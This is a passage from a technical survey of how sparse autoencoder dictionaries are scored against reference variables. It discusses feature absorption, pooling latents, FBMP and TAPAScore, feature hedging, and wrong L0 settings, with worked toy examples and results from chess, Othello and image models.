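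Under the formula, the 0.03 rule also becomes stricter as the coalition improves. After the first ten words, a new latent must add 16 words to pass. At a recall of 0.92, it must add 57. Eight latents with ten words each can't meet that requirement, but one latent for all 80 words would. The coalition would then score 1.00, and the absorption rate would drop to 0.

The unlimited coalition avoids these thresholds, but it is too lenient. Like a probe on all the latents, it would give a perfect score to a dictionary with one latent per word and none for spelling. Such a dictionary would also score 1.00 on any arbitrary list of words, because a coalition could combine the latents for the words on the list.

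Real latents also produce false positives, and a coalition accumulates them. If each of Dictionary 3's latents also fired on two words that do not start with L, and no two latents shared a word, the full coalition would have 200 false positives. Its precision would fall to 0.83 and its F1 to 0.91.

### One absorbed feature, scored by firing and by direction

The rules compared in the letter example all use firings, except that the average over latents first assigns latents by direction. Using decoder directions can lead to a different assessment of the same event, as the toy model of Chanin and colleagues shows. In that model, the general feature is present in 25% of inputs, and the main latent does not fire in the 5% of inputs where the specific feature is also present. Scored by firing, the main latent has the F1 of 0.89 worked out earlier, and the absorbing latent has a perfect score.

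When latents are scored by direction, the main latent has a cosine similarity of 1 with the general feature. The absorbing latent points halfway between the general and specific features, which are perpendicular and equal in length, so its cosine similarity with the specific feature is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The Hungarian algorithm matches the main latent to the general feature and the absorbing latent to the specific feature, because the opposite pairing gives similarities of 0 and 0.71.

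| Score | General feature | Specific feature | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of firing | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Decoder cosine | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.85 (the MCC) |

A researcher who looked only at F1 would conclude that the dictionary has trouble with the general feature, and one who looked only at MCC would conclude that it has trouble with the specific feature. Both results occur because the absorbing latent takes on the general feature's direction. The main latent then doesn't fire on some inputs where the general feature is present, which lowers F1, and the absorbing latent's decoder contains an extra component, which lowers MCC.

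The measures also respond differently to how common the specific feature is. If it appeared in only one of every 1,000 cases of the general feature, the main latent's F1 would be almost 1, while the MCC would still be 0.85, because decoder directions carry no information about frequency. F1 is more relevant here for a researcher who wants to use the main latent as a detector. But if the researcher wants to change the model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to its activations, the mixed direction matters every time it is added.

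Partial absorption shifts the advantage from F1 to MCC, because it lowers MCC slightly but leaves F1 unchanged. In the toy experiment where about a third of the general feature had moved into the absorbing latent, both features would get an F1 of 1.00 with a threshold of zero. The absorbing latent's similarity to its own feature would be about 0.95, giving an MCC of 0.97.

With a larger number of specific features, an average score can hide the failure of one latent. Suppose the general feature has four specific companions, each present in 5% of inputs and never two at once, and each with its own fully absorbing latent. The main latent now fires on only 5 of every 25 inputs that contain the general feature, so its F1 falls to 0.33. The other four latents still fire perfectly, so the average F1 over the five features is 0.87. The MCC, which is also an average, is 0.77.

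A hybrid rule such as SynthSAEBench's, which assigns latents to features by direction and then scores them by firing, is sensitive to small differences in direction. In the original toy model, the absorbing latent is equally close to both features. If it were slightly closer to the specific feature, the rule would score it against that feature and its F1 would be 1.00. If it were slightly closer to the general feature, the rule would score it against that one instead. Its recall would then be 0.20 and its F1 0.33, and the average F1 over the two latents would fall from 0.94 to 0.61. A difference in the typical strengths of the two features would be enough to make the latent closer to one of them.

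The 0.03 rule classifies this example as a split, because adding the absorbing latent to the main one raises the F1 for the general feature from 0.89 to 1.00. The absorption measure would then be zero for the model that Chanin and colleagues built to demonstrate absorption. With perfect precision and a single absorbing latent, the two-step procedure counts absorption only if the specific feature makes up less than about 6% of the general feature's cases. That limit suits the rule's purpose on spelling, where most individual words make up a much smaller share of a letter's cases, but it would be less suitable for a concept with a few large subtypes.

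### What a trained probe changes

These coalitions predict yes if any member fires. The k-sparse probes in the spelling studies and in SAEBench instead learn a weight for each chosen latent and a threshold for the total. Karvonen and colleagues test theirs on held-out examples. In practice, the 0.03 rule applies to the F1 of such a probe, which can be higher or lower than the F1 of a simple union.

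A trained probe can score higher than a union because it can give latents negative weights. Suppose one latent fires on all 1,000 L-words and also on 400 words with L in second place, which gives it an F1 of 0.83. Another latent fires on 300 of those 400 words and on no L-word. Adding it to a union with the first latent changes nothing, but a probe can give it a negative weight, which removes 300 false positives and raises F1 to 0.95. The gain of 0.12 would pass the 0.03 test, so the second latent would count as a main latent for L even though it fires only on words that do not start with L. Chanin and colleagues select latents by the size of their weights in a larger probe, so a latent with a strongly negative weight could in principle be among them.

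A logistic regression can also score lower than the latent it uses. Suppose a latent fires on 100 of the L-words and on 150 other words, which gives it an F1 of 0.16. A logistic regression given only whether this latent fires would estimate a 40% chance of an L-word when it does. That is below the usual 50% cut-off, so the regression would always predict no and its F1 would be 0. It could do better if it were also given how strongly the latent fires, and if that helped to distinguish L-words from the others.

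The score also depends on the order in which latents are added. Klotz and colleagues note that choosing the latents with the best individual scores tends to produce a redundant group. If Dictionary 1 had a second, identical lower-case latent, it would rank above the upper-case one on individual F1. Adding the duplicate would not raise the score, so a rule that stops at the first small gain would leave the dictionary at 0.70. A method that adds whichever latent best covers the remaining words would choose the upper-case latent second and reach 0.96.

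## When should several latents count together for one variable?

When a dictionary splits the words that start with L between a lower-case latent and an upper-case latent, its best single latent gets a mediocre score, while the pair gets a nearly perfect one. The fair score depends on whether the two latents should count together for one variable.

### The case for pooling

The researcher decides how broad each label is, and the model's distinctions may not match those labels. If the reference variables included "starts with lower-case l" and "starts with upper-case L" instead of "starts with L", the same two latents would each score almost perfectly. It seems unfair to give a dictionary a lower score because a researcher listed one variable instead of two. Chanin and colleagues say of this pair that a user might prefer one latent for the letter or one for each case, depending on the context.

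Pooling latents is also appropriate when checking whether information is missing, because another latent may fire on the upper-case words even if the lower-case latent doesn't.

Some variables don't fit into a single unit. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, give the example of an object's orientation in an image. If one number stores the angle, 1 degree and 359 degrees lie at opposite ends of the scale, although they look almost the same. Storing the sine and the cosine keeps them close together but takes two numbers. Ridgeway and Mozer conclude that a good representation need not confine each factor to one or a few units, though they grant that doing so makes the representation easier to interpret. Their argument is convincing for angles, but it doesn't obviously extend to a yes/no variable such as "starts with L".

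### The case against

Someone monitoring a model for a behaviour would ideally use one latent whose activity indicates that behaviour. A group of latents is harder to use, and finding its members takes labelled examples, which could instead be used to train a linear probe. *From Isolation to Entanglement* found that probes identified concepts much better than SAEs under most conditions, and it recommends supervised methods when the concepts are known in advance. SAEs are attractive because they find concepts without labels, and needing labels to group latents removes much of that advantage.

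Pooling can also produce a high score for a variable the dictionary hasn't learned, because enough narrow latents can together reproduce any variable, as the invented dictionary with one latent per word showed. This is easier in larger dictionaries, which offer more candidates. A dictionary of 128 latents has 341,376 possible groups of three, and one of 4,096 has more than 11 billion. Even without grouping, some latents in a very large dictionary will match a concept by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on probing scores alone.

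### Completeness puts a price on spreading

A similar debate took place in research on disentangled representations, in which each unit should capture one factor behind the data, such as an object's colour or position. Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed three scores in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. Disentanglement is high if each unit captures at most one factor, and informativeness is high if all the units together predict the factors well. Completeness is high if each factor is captured by a single unit.

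To compute completeness, they train a model to predict a factor from all the units and work out how much each unit contributes to the prediction. For a dictionary with $L$ latents, let $P_l$ be latent $l$'s share of the total contribution for one variable. Completeness is then

$$C = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P_l \log_L P_l$$

A variable's completeness is 1 if only one latent contributes to predicting it and 0 if all $L$ latents contribute equally. Completeness can therefore be low even when the latents together predict the variable perfectly.

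Eastwood and Williams tested the scores on computer-generated images of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour values. The model with the highest completeness still used three of its ten units for the angle around the teapot. They accept that one unit of the kind they studied cannot accurately capture a circular factor, so low completeness is not always a fault.

Completeness has two further problems when applied to SAEs. The first is that it depends on the size of the dictionary, because the logarithm has base $L$. If two latents contribute equally, completeness is 0.70 in a representation with ten units but 0.93 in a dictionary with 16,384 latents. In the larger dictionary, completeness would fall to 0.50 if 128 latents contributed equally.

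Completeness also doesn't measure whether a person could understand the parts. Suppose that in the larger dictionary a general latent makes 92% of the contribution and eight latents for single words make 1% each. Completeness is then 0.95, which is higher than for an even split between lower and upper case, even though the even split is much easier to understand.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, later added a score for ease of reading, meaning how simple a predictor can be and still recover the factors, and another for the size of the representation. They included size because larger representations tend to do better on the other scores. On images with seven known factors, informativeness rose from 0.75 with five units to 1.00 with 100, and ease of reading rose from 0.74 to 0.90. SAEs have thousands of latents, so they probably benefit in the same way.

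*From Isolation to Entanglement* applied these scores to SAEs for two language models, using generated sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Disentanglement, informativeness and ease of reading were high, but completeness was relatively low. Most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was usually spread over several latents. A k-sparse probe's performance generally stopped improving at about ten latents, which is a lot for four concepts in simple sentences.

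Other estimates of the spread vary widely. *Many Are My Names* (2026) cites averages of about 1.5 to 3 latents per feature from Gemma Scope and SAEBench, while *AlignSAE* (2025) reports hundreds to thousands of latents per concept for an ordinary SAE. The low estimates come from k-sparse probes, and SAEBench's 0.03 rule excludes small contributions, so these estimates are probably closer to a minimum. The formula in *AlignSAE* uses each latent's average activity on examples of the concept without comparing it with activity on other examples. A latent that fires on every sentence therefore adds to the total for every concept, which probably makes the estimates far too high.

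### Coverage and reconstruction on board games

In 2024, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* already found a large gap between single-latent and pooled scores on two small language models. One was trained on transcripts of 16 million chess games and the other on transcripts of 20 million Othello games. The transcripts list only the moves, but the models track the board internally. Each combination of a piece and a square is a reference variable, for a total of 768 in chess and 128 in Othello.

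Coverage averages the F1 of the best single latent for each variable, while board reconstruction pools latents. On 1,000 training games, the researchers find every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for a variable. On 1,000 other games, they predict that the variable is present whenever any of those latents fires. They then compute an F1 for each board position and average the results. Any number of latents can count together for a variable, and adding one doesn't have to improve the score, but each must meet the precision threshold.

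The best scores were:

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage suggests that the dictionaries have lost about half of the models' information about the board, but reconstruction suggests that they have kept most of it. Part of the gap comes from the different ways of averaging. The researchers attribute the gap to the many latents that detect a configuration of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a latent is precise for the pawn but fires on only a small share of the positions with a pawn on e4, although many such latents together cover most of those positions.

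So the high reconstruction score is good evidence that the dictionary captures the board state, but weaker evidence that it represents "pawn on e4" in a usable form, because "pawn on e4 while a knight is on f3" is not a natural type of pawn on e4. These latents are more like the word-specific latents in the spelling studies than like the lower-case and upper-case pair.

Pooling can also lower a score if the requirement for including a latent is too strict. For the variable "the player to move can give check", the best single latent scored 0.54 and the pooled latents 0.27, because few latents for it reached the required 95% precision. For forks, where one piece attacks several others at once, the scores were 0.38 and 0.13. A separate breakdown in the paper gives lower figures for the positions of pieces, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, and the paper doesn't explain why these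 differ from the main results.

A high pooled score needs a baseline for each variable. For "the player to move has a queen", pooling gave 0.97 on the trained chess model and 0.95 on the model with random weights, because the answer is easy to guess from how long the game has lasted. The researchers left pieces on their starting squares out of the main test for the same reason. Including these pieces raised the reconstruction score from 0.01 to 0.52 for an SAE on the model's first layer, which holds very little information about the board.

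### Building a coalition one latent at a time

Klotz and colleagues tested pooling on photographs. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on activations from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, which turn each photograph into an activation vector. The reference variables came from two annotated collections. CUB has photographs of birds labeled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape, and COCO has everyday scenes labeled for 80 kinds of object.

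Their method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), builds a coalition for one attribute as follows:

1. Treat each latent as on if its activity is above zero and off otherwise. List all the images that have the attribute.
2. Pick the latent whose firings best match the images on the list.
3. Cross off every image on which that latent fires.
4. Predict "yes" for every image on which at least one of the chosen latents fires, and compute F1 against the original labels.
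5. If F1 has not risen, drop the newest latent and stop. Otherwise return to step 2, unless the coalition has reached its maximum size.

Suppose ten birds have a striped breast. Latent A fires on six of them and on nothing else, for an F1 of 0.75. Latent B fires on five of the same six and on nothing else, for an F1 of 0.67. Latent C fires on three of the other four and on one bird without stripes, for an F1 of 0.43. Combining the two latents with the highest F1, A and B, leaves the score at 0.75. FBMP excludes the six birds that A has covered, picks C next and reaches 0.90.

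The way latents are chosen can change the score a lot. Klotz and colleagues compared FBMP with taking the ten latents that had the best individual scores, using Matryoshka SAEs on COCO. After subtracting a chance baseline, the top-ten method scored 0.08 with a dictionary of 256 latents and 0.16 with one of 2,048, while FBMP scored 0.34 and 0.40. The top-ten method got worse as it added latents, because it has no stopping rule and the extra latents bring in false positives.

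For step 2, Klotz and colleagues recommend a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision $P$ than to recall $R$:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

Adding later latents can recover images that the first one missed but can't remove false positives. Choosing latents by ordinary F1 gives a better score after the first latent, but the score tends to stop improving earlier.

The paper's formula for the final matching score joins the latents with "and", so a coalition would predict "yes" only when all its members fire. This is almost certainly a misprint for "or", which both the algorithm and the paper's later test on edited images use. The scores would make little sense with "and", because FBMP is designed to pick latents that fire on different images. For example, latents A and C never fire together, so their joint score would be 0.

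Klotz and colleagues motivate pooling with the attribute "striped belly", which a dictionary might divide between a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies. Recovering the attribute from those two latents would take "and", since "or" would also match striped wings and plain bellies. FBMP can therefore recover a variable that the dictionary divides into alternatives, such as lower and upper case, but not one that it represents as a combination of features. A low score on an attribute of the second kind may still be an apparent miss.

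The stopping rule is also lenient. Adding a latent raises F1 whenever the share of its new firings that are correct is more than half the current F1. If a coalition has an F1 of 0.40, a latent can join even if 79% of its new firings are wrong. Choosing latents for precision makes this less likely, but the rule requires no minimum gain.

### Photographs: one latent against up to three

With at most three latents per attribute, FBMP beat the best single latent for all four SAE designs on both collections. If FBMP chooses by ordinary F1, this would be partly automatic on raw scores, because it starts with the best single latent and keeps others only if they help, so it can't do worse on the same images.

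Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score that an untrained SAE gets under the same matching rule. Untrained SAEs score above zero. For example, a latent that fires on every image has an F1 of 0.18 for an attribute present in 10% of the images. The untrained score also rose steadily with dictionary size, as expected if more candidates produce more chance matches. Since pooling helps the untrained SAE too, an advantage that remains after the subtraction is evidence that trained latents complement one another.

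When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per attribute for one SAE on CUB, half the attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten. The researchers suggest that the SAE has not properly learned an attribute that needs so many. Scores changed little beyond three latents, which became the default limit. Even the pooled scores stayed well below those of linear probes, so splitting into a few alternatives explains only part of the gap.

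For one design, JumpReLU, trained on CLIP vectors of the bird photographs, the single-latent score fell slowly as the dictionary grew, while the pooled score dipped at 256 latents and then rose up to 4,096 latents. A researcher would therefore prefer a small dictionary under the single-latent rule and a large one under the pooled rule. Splitting would produce this pattern, because each latent in a larger dictionary covers less of an attribute.

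### Changing one thing in the picture

A group of latents can match an attribute's labels without representing the attribute. One latent that matched "sports ball" in COCO fired most strongly on four tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. Subtracting an untrained baseline's score does not remove such matches, because the latent has learned a real pattern that occurs alongside the object.

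To detect them, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures in which one attribute changes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one kind of object disappears.

The test treats a coalition as on if any of its latents fires. If the edit turns it on, the change is +1, if the edit turns it off, the change is −1, and otherwise the change is 0. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, is

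$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem}$$

where $\Delta_{add}$ is the average change in the coalitions for the added attributes and $\Delta_{rem}$ is the average change in those for the removed ones. A perfect dictionary would score 2 on the birds. On the scenes, where edits only remove objects, it would score 1. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on both.

Klotz and colleagues also checked coalitions for attributes that the edits were not meant to change. These still switched in 12% of cases on the scenes and 21% on the birds. The rate for birds is not negligible, though the researchers consider these rates low. Some of the switching may come from faulty edits, which they estimate could affect roughly 10% of the bird pairs that passed their automatic filter.

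In several cases, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less well to the edits. For TopK SAEs on CLIP vectors of birds, the matching score rose up to 2,048 latents, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes, matching improved with size for every design and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that, the TAPAScore fell for TopK and BatchTopK, but for JumpReLU only at 4,096. Across dictionaries, better pooled matching correlated with a better response on the birds, but almost not at all on the scenes.

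However, the Matryoshka SAEs kept improving on the scenes up to 2,048 latents, although their responses were weaker overall. With DINOv2, the declines on the scenes were mild, and the Matryoshka SAEs responded best to the bird edits at the largest sizes. The paper's advice to prefer moderate dictionary sizes is therefore based mainly on the CLIP results.

Pooling does not seem to cause the decline. For JumpReLU on CLIP vectors of birds, the best single latent's response fell once the dictionary exceeded 512 latents, while the coalitions' response stayed roughly level. For TopK with DINOv2, both responses fell, but the single latent's fell much more sharply. One plausible explanation is that the best latent in a larger dictionary covers fewer cases, so an edit more often affects a different latent, which a coalition can also include. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from other explanations,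 such as larger dictionaries tending to pick up features of the scene that merely accompany the object.

### When a coalition earns its score

A probe on the reconstruction can test whether the dictionary still carries information about the variable, without grouping any latents. A pooled score should also show that the dictionary represents the variable in a few latents that a person can find and use. Six conditions help to establish this, and the latent for "short", which absorbed "starts with S", illustrates how much each condition excludes.

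Several latents should count together only if there are few of them and each adds noticeably to the score. The lower-case and upper-case latents for L easily meet both conditions. Word-specific latents usually fail both, because a letter can have dozens of them and each typically adds far less than 0.03 to F1. But a broad absorbing latent, such as the one for "st" anywhere in a token, might add enough to qualify. A minimum score for the best single latent, like the F1 of 0.4 in *Tree SAE*, would also exclude groups in which every latent covers only a small part of the variable.

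A limit on the number of latents is not enough without a minimum gain. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) looks for latents that represent objects in an image generator. The method ranks the latents and takes the fewest top-ranked ones needed for a probe to reach 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all of them, up to a maximum of 64. This ties the coalition's size to what the dictionary can achieve, but a probe can be highly accurate on small objects without detecting them. If an object fills 10% of the image, a probe that always answers "no" is 90% accurate. If the full probe is 94% accurate, the target is only 89.3%, so a single useless latent would pass.

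The chance baseline has to match the kind of luck that might produce the score. An untrained SAE shows how much a larger pool of candidates helps, and a model with random weights shows how much can be predicted from the surface of the input, as with the queen in chess. Neither would rule out the "short" latent, which reflects something the model has learned about a word. A better control would build coalitions for arbitrary lists of words, each with as many words as start with S and about the same word frequencies. Word-specific latents would do as well on those lists as on the real one, while a general latent for S, or the two latents for L, would do much worse.

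Choosing the coalition on one set of data and scoring it on another also helps, provided that related examples stay in the same set. The "short" latent easily passes this check if the same words appear in both sets. On new words, it can't contribute to the score, but the two latents for L still can. The board-game researchers put each game entirely in one set, and Baker does the same with all the pieces of each image. FBMP, as Klotz and colleagues describe it, chooses and scores each coalition on the same labels and relies on the untrained baseline to correct for chance.

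The "short" latent clearly passes only one of the conditions, the causal check, because the model relies on the latent's S component to name the first letter. Causal evidence therefore rules out accidental matches but not absorbed exceptions. It can also reveal latents missing from a coalition. After weakening the chosen latents, Baker uses a probe on the edited activation vector to see whether the concept is still detectable, which it could be if other latents carry it. The same test on spelling would show that the letter S is still detectable in "short" after a researcher switches off the general latent.

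A larger coalition of latents could detect a variable well but be a poor tool for changing the model's behaviour, because each member may bring its own side effects. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, artificially activating the best latent for a concept strengthened that concept but often shifted others as well. In most of the SAEs tested, the combined effect on the other concepts was larger than the average effect on the intended one. Activating two latents at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

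The last condition is that a person can name the parts before looking at the dictionary. The lower-case and upper-case latents for L meet it, but the "short" latent does not. Applied strictly, this condition would also reject some reasonable splits, such as the base64 latent for strings that encode text. A looser version would let researchers describe a part after seeing its examples and then test the description on new inputs. The "short" latent would pass that test as a detector of the word "short". The looser version therefore works only if the descriptions of all the parts together give a rule for the variable that is shorter than a list of words.

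## When should one latent count for several variables?

A match table lists the latents that track each variable best. Researchers usually choose the latents for each variable separately, so the same latent can turn up next to several variables. Four quite different kinds of latent can cause this:

- A latent fires for unrelated things, such as base64 strings and the names of rivers.
- A latent stands for a part that several variables share. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a latent for "yellow" that could serve "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat".
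- An absorbing latent carries a specific feature and a general one together, as the latent for "short" also carries "starts with S".
- A latent mixes correlated features because the dictionary is too narrow to give each one its own latent. This is feature hedging.

### Unrelated meanings and shared parts

F1 can't distinguish a latent that mixes unrelated variables from one that represents something several variables share. Suppose a test set contains 50 base64 strings and 50 river names, and one latent fires on all of them and nothing else. Its precision is 0.50 and its recall is 1 for either variable, so its F1 is 0.67. A latent for "yellow" that fires on 100 yellow birds, including all 50 with a yellow crown, gets the same score for "yellow crown".

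The two latents differ in their false positives. The other 50 birds all have some yellow, so one short description covers everything the bird latent fires on. The latent that fires on both rivers and base64 has no such description, and a person who sees it fire can't tell which of the two is present.

Units that respond to several features are called polysemantic. Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron can be polysemantic even when the feature directions are at right angles, because those directions don't line up with individual neurons. That explanation doesn't apply to SAEs, since training can point each latent in any direction.

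Klotz and colleagues interpret a reused latent differently depending on the credit rule. If each attribute gets only one latent, reuse suggests that the latent is polysemantic. If an attribute can be matched to a coalition of latents, the shared latent may supply the common part while others supply the rest. This reading is reasonable for "yellow", but as with "striped belly", a coalition joined by "or" can't exclude birds that are yellow in the wrong place. Requiring both "yellow" and "crown" to fire wouldn't exclude them all either, because a bird with a black crown and a yellow throat has both yellow and a crown.

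The "yellow" latent should therefore get full credit for "yellow" and only partial credit for "yellow crown". Editing the picture to turn the crown black while leaving the throat yellow would show the difference, because a latent for "yellow" should keep firing and a latent for "yellow crown" should stop.

### Why a shortage of latents rewards mixing

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues start with a dictionary that has one latent and data that has two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The features are at right angles and have strength 1 whenever they are present. In one version, $f_1$ is present in 25% of inputs, and $f_2$ is present in a fifth of those inputs and no others.

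Suppose the latent fires whenever $f_1$ is present. If it adds nothing along $f_2$, the squared error in that direction is 1 on a fifth of these inputs and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.20. If it always adds 0.2 of $f_2$, the error is 0.64 on a fifth of the inputs and 0.04 on the rest, for an average of 0.16. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a small error on every input can be better than a large error on a few. The best fixed amount to add is the average of $f_2$ over these inputs, which is 0.2.

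The encoder can reduce the error further by responding to $f_2$ as well, because the latent then fires more strongly when both features are present. If the encoder and decoder use the same direction, the best direction is proportional to $f_1 + 0.24 f_2$, which is close to the trained SAE's share of about a quarter. Averaged over all inputs, the error falls from 0.050 for a clean latent to 0.038 for the mixed one.

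The decoder bias matters too, because it adds the same vector on every input. It can supply the average amount of $f_2$ found when $f_1$ is absent, which leaves the latent to supply only the difference. For a latent that fires exactly when $f_1$ is present, the best amount of $f_2$ to add is therefore the probability of $f_2$ when $f_1$ is present minus its probability when $f_1$ is absent. This gives the right sign in all four cases that Chanin and colleagues trained:

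| Relation between the features | Probability of $f_2$ with $f_1$ | Probability of $f_2$ without $f_1$ | Difference | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | $f_1$ only |
| Hierarchy | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$, if the sparsity penalty is weak |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ |

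A stronger sparsity penalty prevented the mixing only for positively correlated features. With these features, an encoder that responds to $f_2$ also makes the latent fire on some inputs that contain $f_2$ alone, and the penalty raises the loss for those extra firings. In a hierarchy, $f_2$ never occurs alone, so mixing causes no extra firings. A negative component can't cause extra firings either.

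When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered both correlated features perfectly. This held for positive and negative correlations, even with the weak penalty, so the mixing in those cases came from having too few latents. For hierarchical features, a second latent leads to absorption instead.

Scores based on firing may not reveal hedging at all. In the hierarchical example, the mixed latent fires on exactly the inputs that contain $f_1$, so its F1 for the general feature is 1. For the specific feature, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. If its encoder and decoder share the direction above, it fires at about 0.97 on $f_1$ alone and at 1.20 on both features together. A scoring rule with a separate threshold for each variable could then give this one latent a perfect score on both.

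Klotz and colleagues deliberately rule this out. They count only whether a latent fires, and regard a latent that marks different concepts by firing at different strengths as insufficiently disentangled. The perfect score would also be fragile, because once the strength of $f_1$ varies between inputs, a strong $f_1$ alone can look the same as both features together.

### How hedging differs from absorption

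Hedging and absorption can involve the same two hierarchical features, but they leave different patterns in the weights. Here β is the amount of hedging and δ the amount of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged latent | $f_1 + \beta f_2$ | $f_1 + \beta f_2$ |
| Main latent under absorption | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Absorbing latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

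Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder in roughly the same way, while absorption makes them differ. Reconstruction error causes hedging, which needs only a correlation between the features and gets worse in narrower dictionaries. The pressure for sparsity causes absorption, which needs the features to form a hierarchy, or something close to one, and gets worse in wider dictionaries.

Widening a hedged dictionary can therefore replace hedging with absorption. Once $f_2$ has its own latent, the general latent's decoder loses its $f_2$ component, and the $f_2$ component of its encoder may change from positive to negative. Narrowing the dictionary does the reverse. Matryoshka training, which uses nested portions of the dictionary, reduces absorption but increases hedging.

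Not every paper uses these words the same way. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for specific concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, that collapse into one shared direction for fruit. If the differences between the fruits are gone, this is a true miss for each fruit, even though the shared latent fires for all of them.

Their model gives each fruit the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is common to all fruits and $r_i$ belongs to one. If k fruits are present and each firing costs λ, separate latents reconstruct the input exactly at a cost of λk. A single fruit latent costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The shared latent is cheaper when

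$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.50 for two fruits and 0.33 for four. For one fruit there is no threshold, because the shared latent doesn't reduce the number of firings and only adds error. A token usually names only one fruit, so this formula can't explain why a language-model dictionary would have a "fruit" latent and no latent for apples. A shortage of latents is a more plausible reason.

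*HiPACE* also describes hedging as a mismatch between encoder and decoder, the opposite of the pattern in *Feature Hedging*. It rules out hedging in its SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160M because their encoder and decoder directions nearly agree, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But hedging as originally defined in *Feature Hedging* would produce close agreement, so this result doesn't rule it out.

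### Hedging in language models

The hedging test for language models adds latents to a trained SAE, on the assumption that a feature mixed into an old latent will leave it once the feature has its own latent. In one example, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents for Gemma-2-2B and trained it for another 250 million tokens. The new latent fires on links to CSS stylesheets in HTML code. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links. Stylesheets are only one of the things that "rel" can link to, so the two latents form a rough hierarchy of the kind that should cause hedging. This is one chosen case, but random drift during training would be unlikely to cause the largest loss in such a closely related latent.

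Across many SAEs, hedging was especially high at 4,096 latents or fewer and varied little by layer. BatchTopK SAEs showed more hedging than SAEs with an L1 penalty, possibly because the L1 penalty discourages mixing positively correlated features, as it did in the toy model.

The test may somewhat exaggerate the effect of width. It always adds 64 latents, which enlarges a dictionary of 128 latents by 50% but one of 65,536 by about 0.1%. Since the score averages the movement over all the old latents, it would probably fall with width even if each new latent disturbed the same number of old ones. The result is still good evidence that hedging occurs, but it doesn't show how quickly adding latents would remove it.

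### The wrong L0 also mixes features

A dictionary with enough latents for every feature can still mix features if too few latents may fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrate this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five features, each present in 40% of inputs, so an average input contains two. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five perfectly.

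They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the shared feature. When they made the correlations negative, these components became negative too, and when they removed the correlations, the latents did not mix features.

A larger experiment used 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent in the SAE was at least partly wrong. The SAE's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with the correct directions and the same L0. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would reject the correct dictionary. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

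The reason is similar to the one for hedging. Suppose features i and j are both present, with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but the budget lets only latent i fire. The squared error is then $m_j^2$. If latent i tilts slightly towards feature j, by an amount ε, the error becomes

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2} \approx m_j^2 - 2\varepsilon m_i m_j.$$

On inputs where feature j is absent or its own latent also fires, the tilt adds an error proportional only to ε². For a small enough ε, the gain outweighs this error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

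This proof doesn't fully explain the experiments. It predicts a tilt that is always positive, because strengths are positive, but the trained SAEs learned negative components for negatively correlated features and none for uncorrelated ones. The proof leaves out bias terms, and a bias that supplies the average amount of each feature may account for the difference, as it does in the one-latent case.

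The paper's numerical example also shows how close this problem is to absorption. It has two latents, only one of which can fire on each input. Feature 1 occurs alone in 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 in another 40%, and feature 2 never occurs alone. The correct dictionary has an expected error of 0.40. If the first latent mixes the features in a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, the error falls to about 0.15. But the example keeps the second latent fixed on feature 2. If that latent could also move, it could point halfway between the two features and bring the error to zero while the first latent still represented only feature 1. This would be full absorption. Allowing too few latents to fire can therefore cause either problem, depending on how the features occur together.

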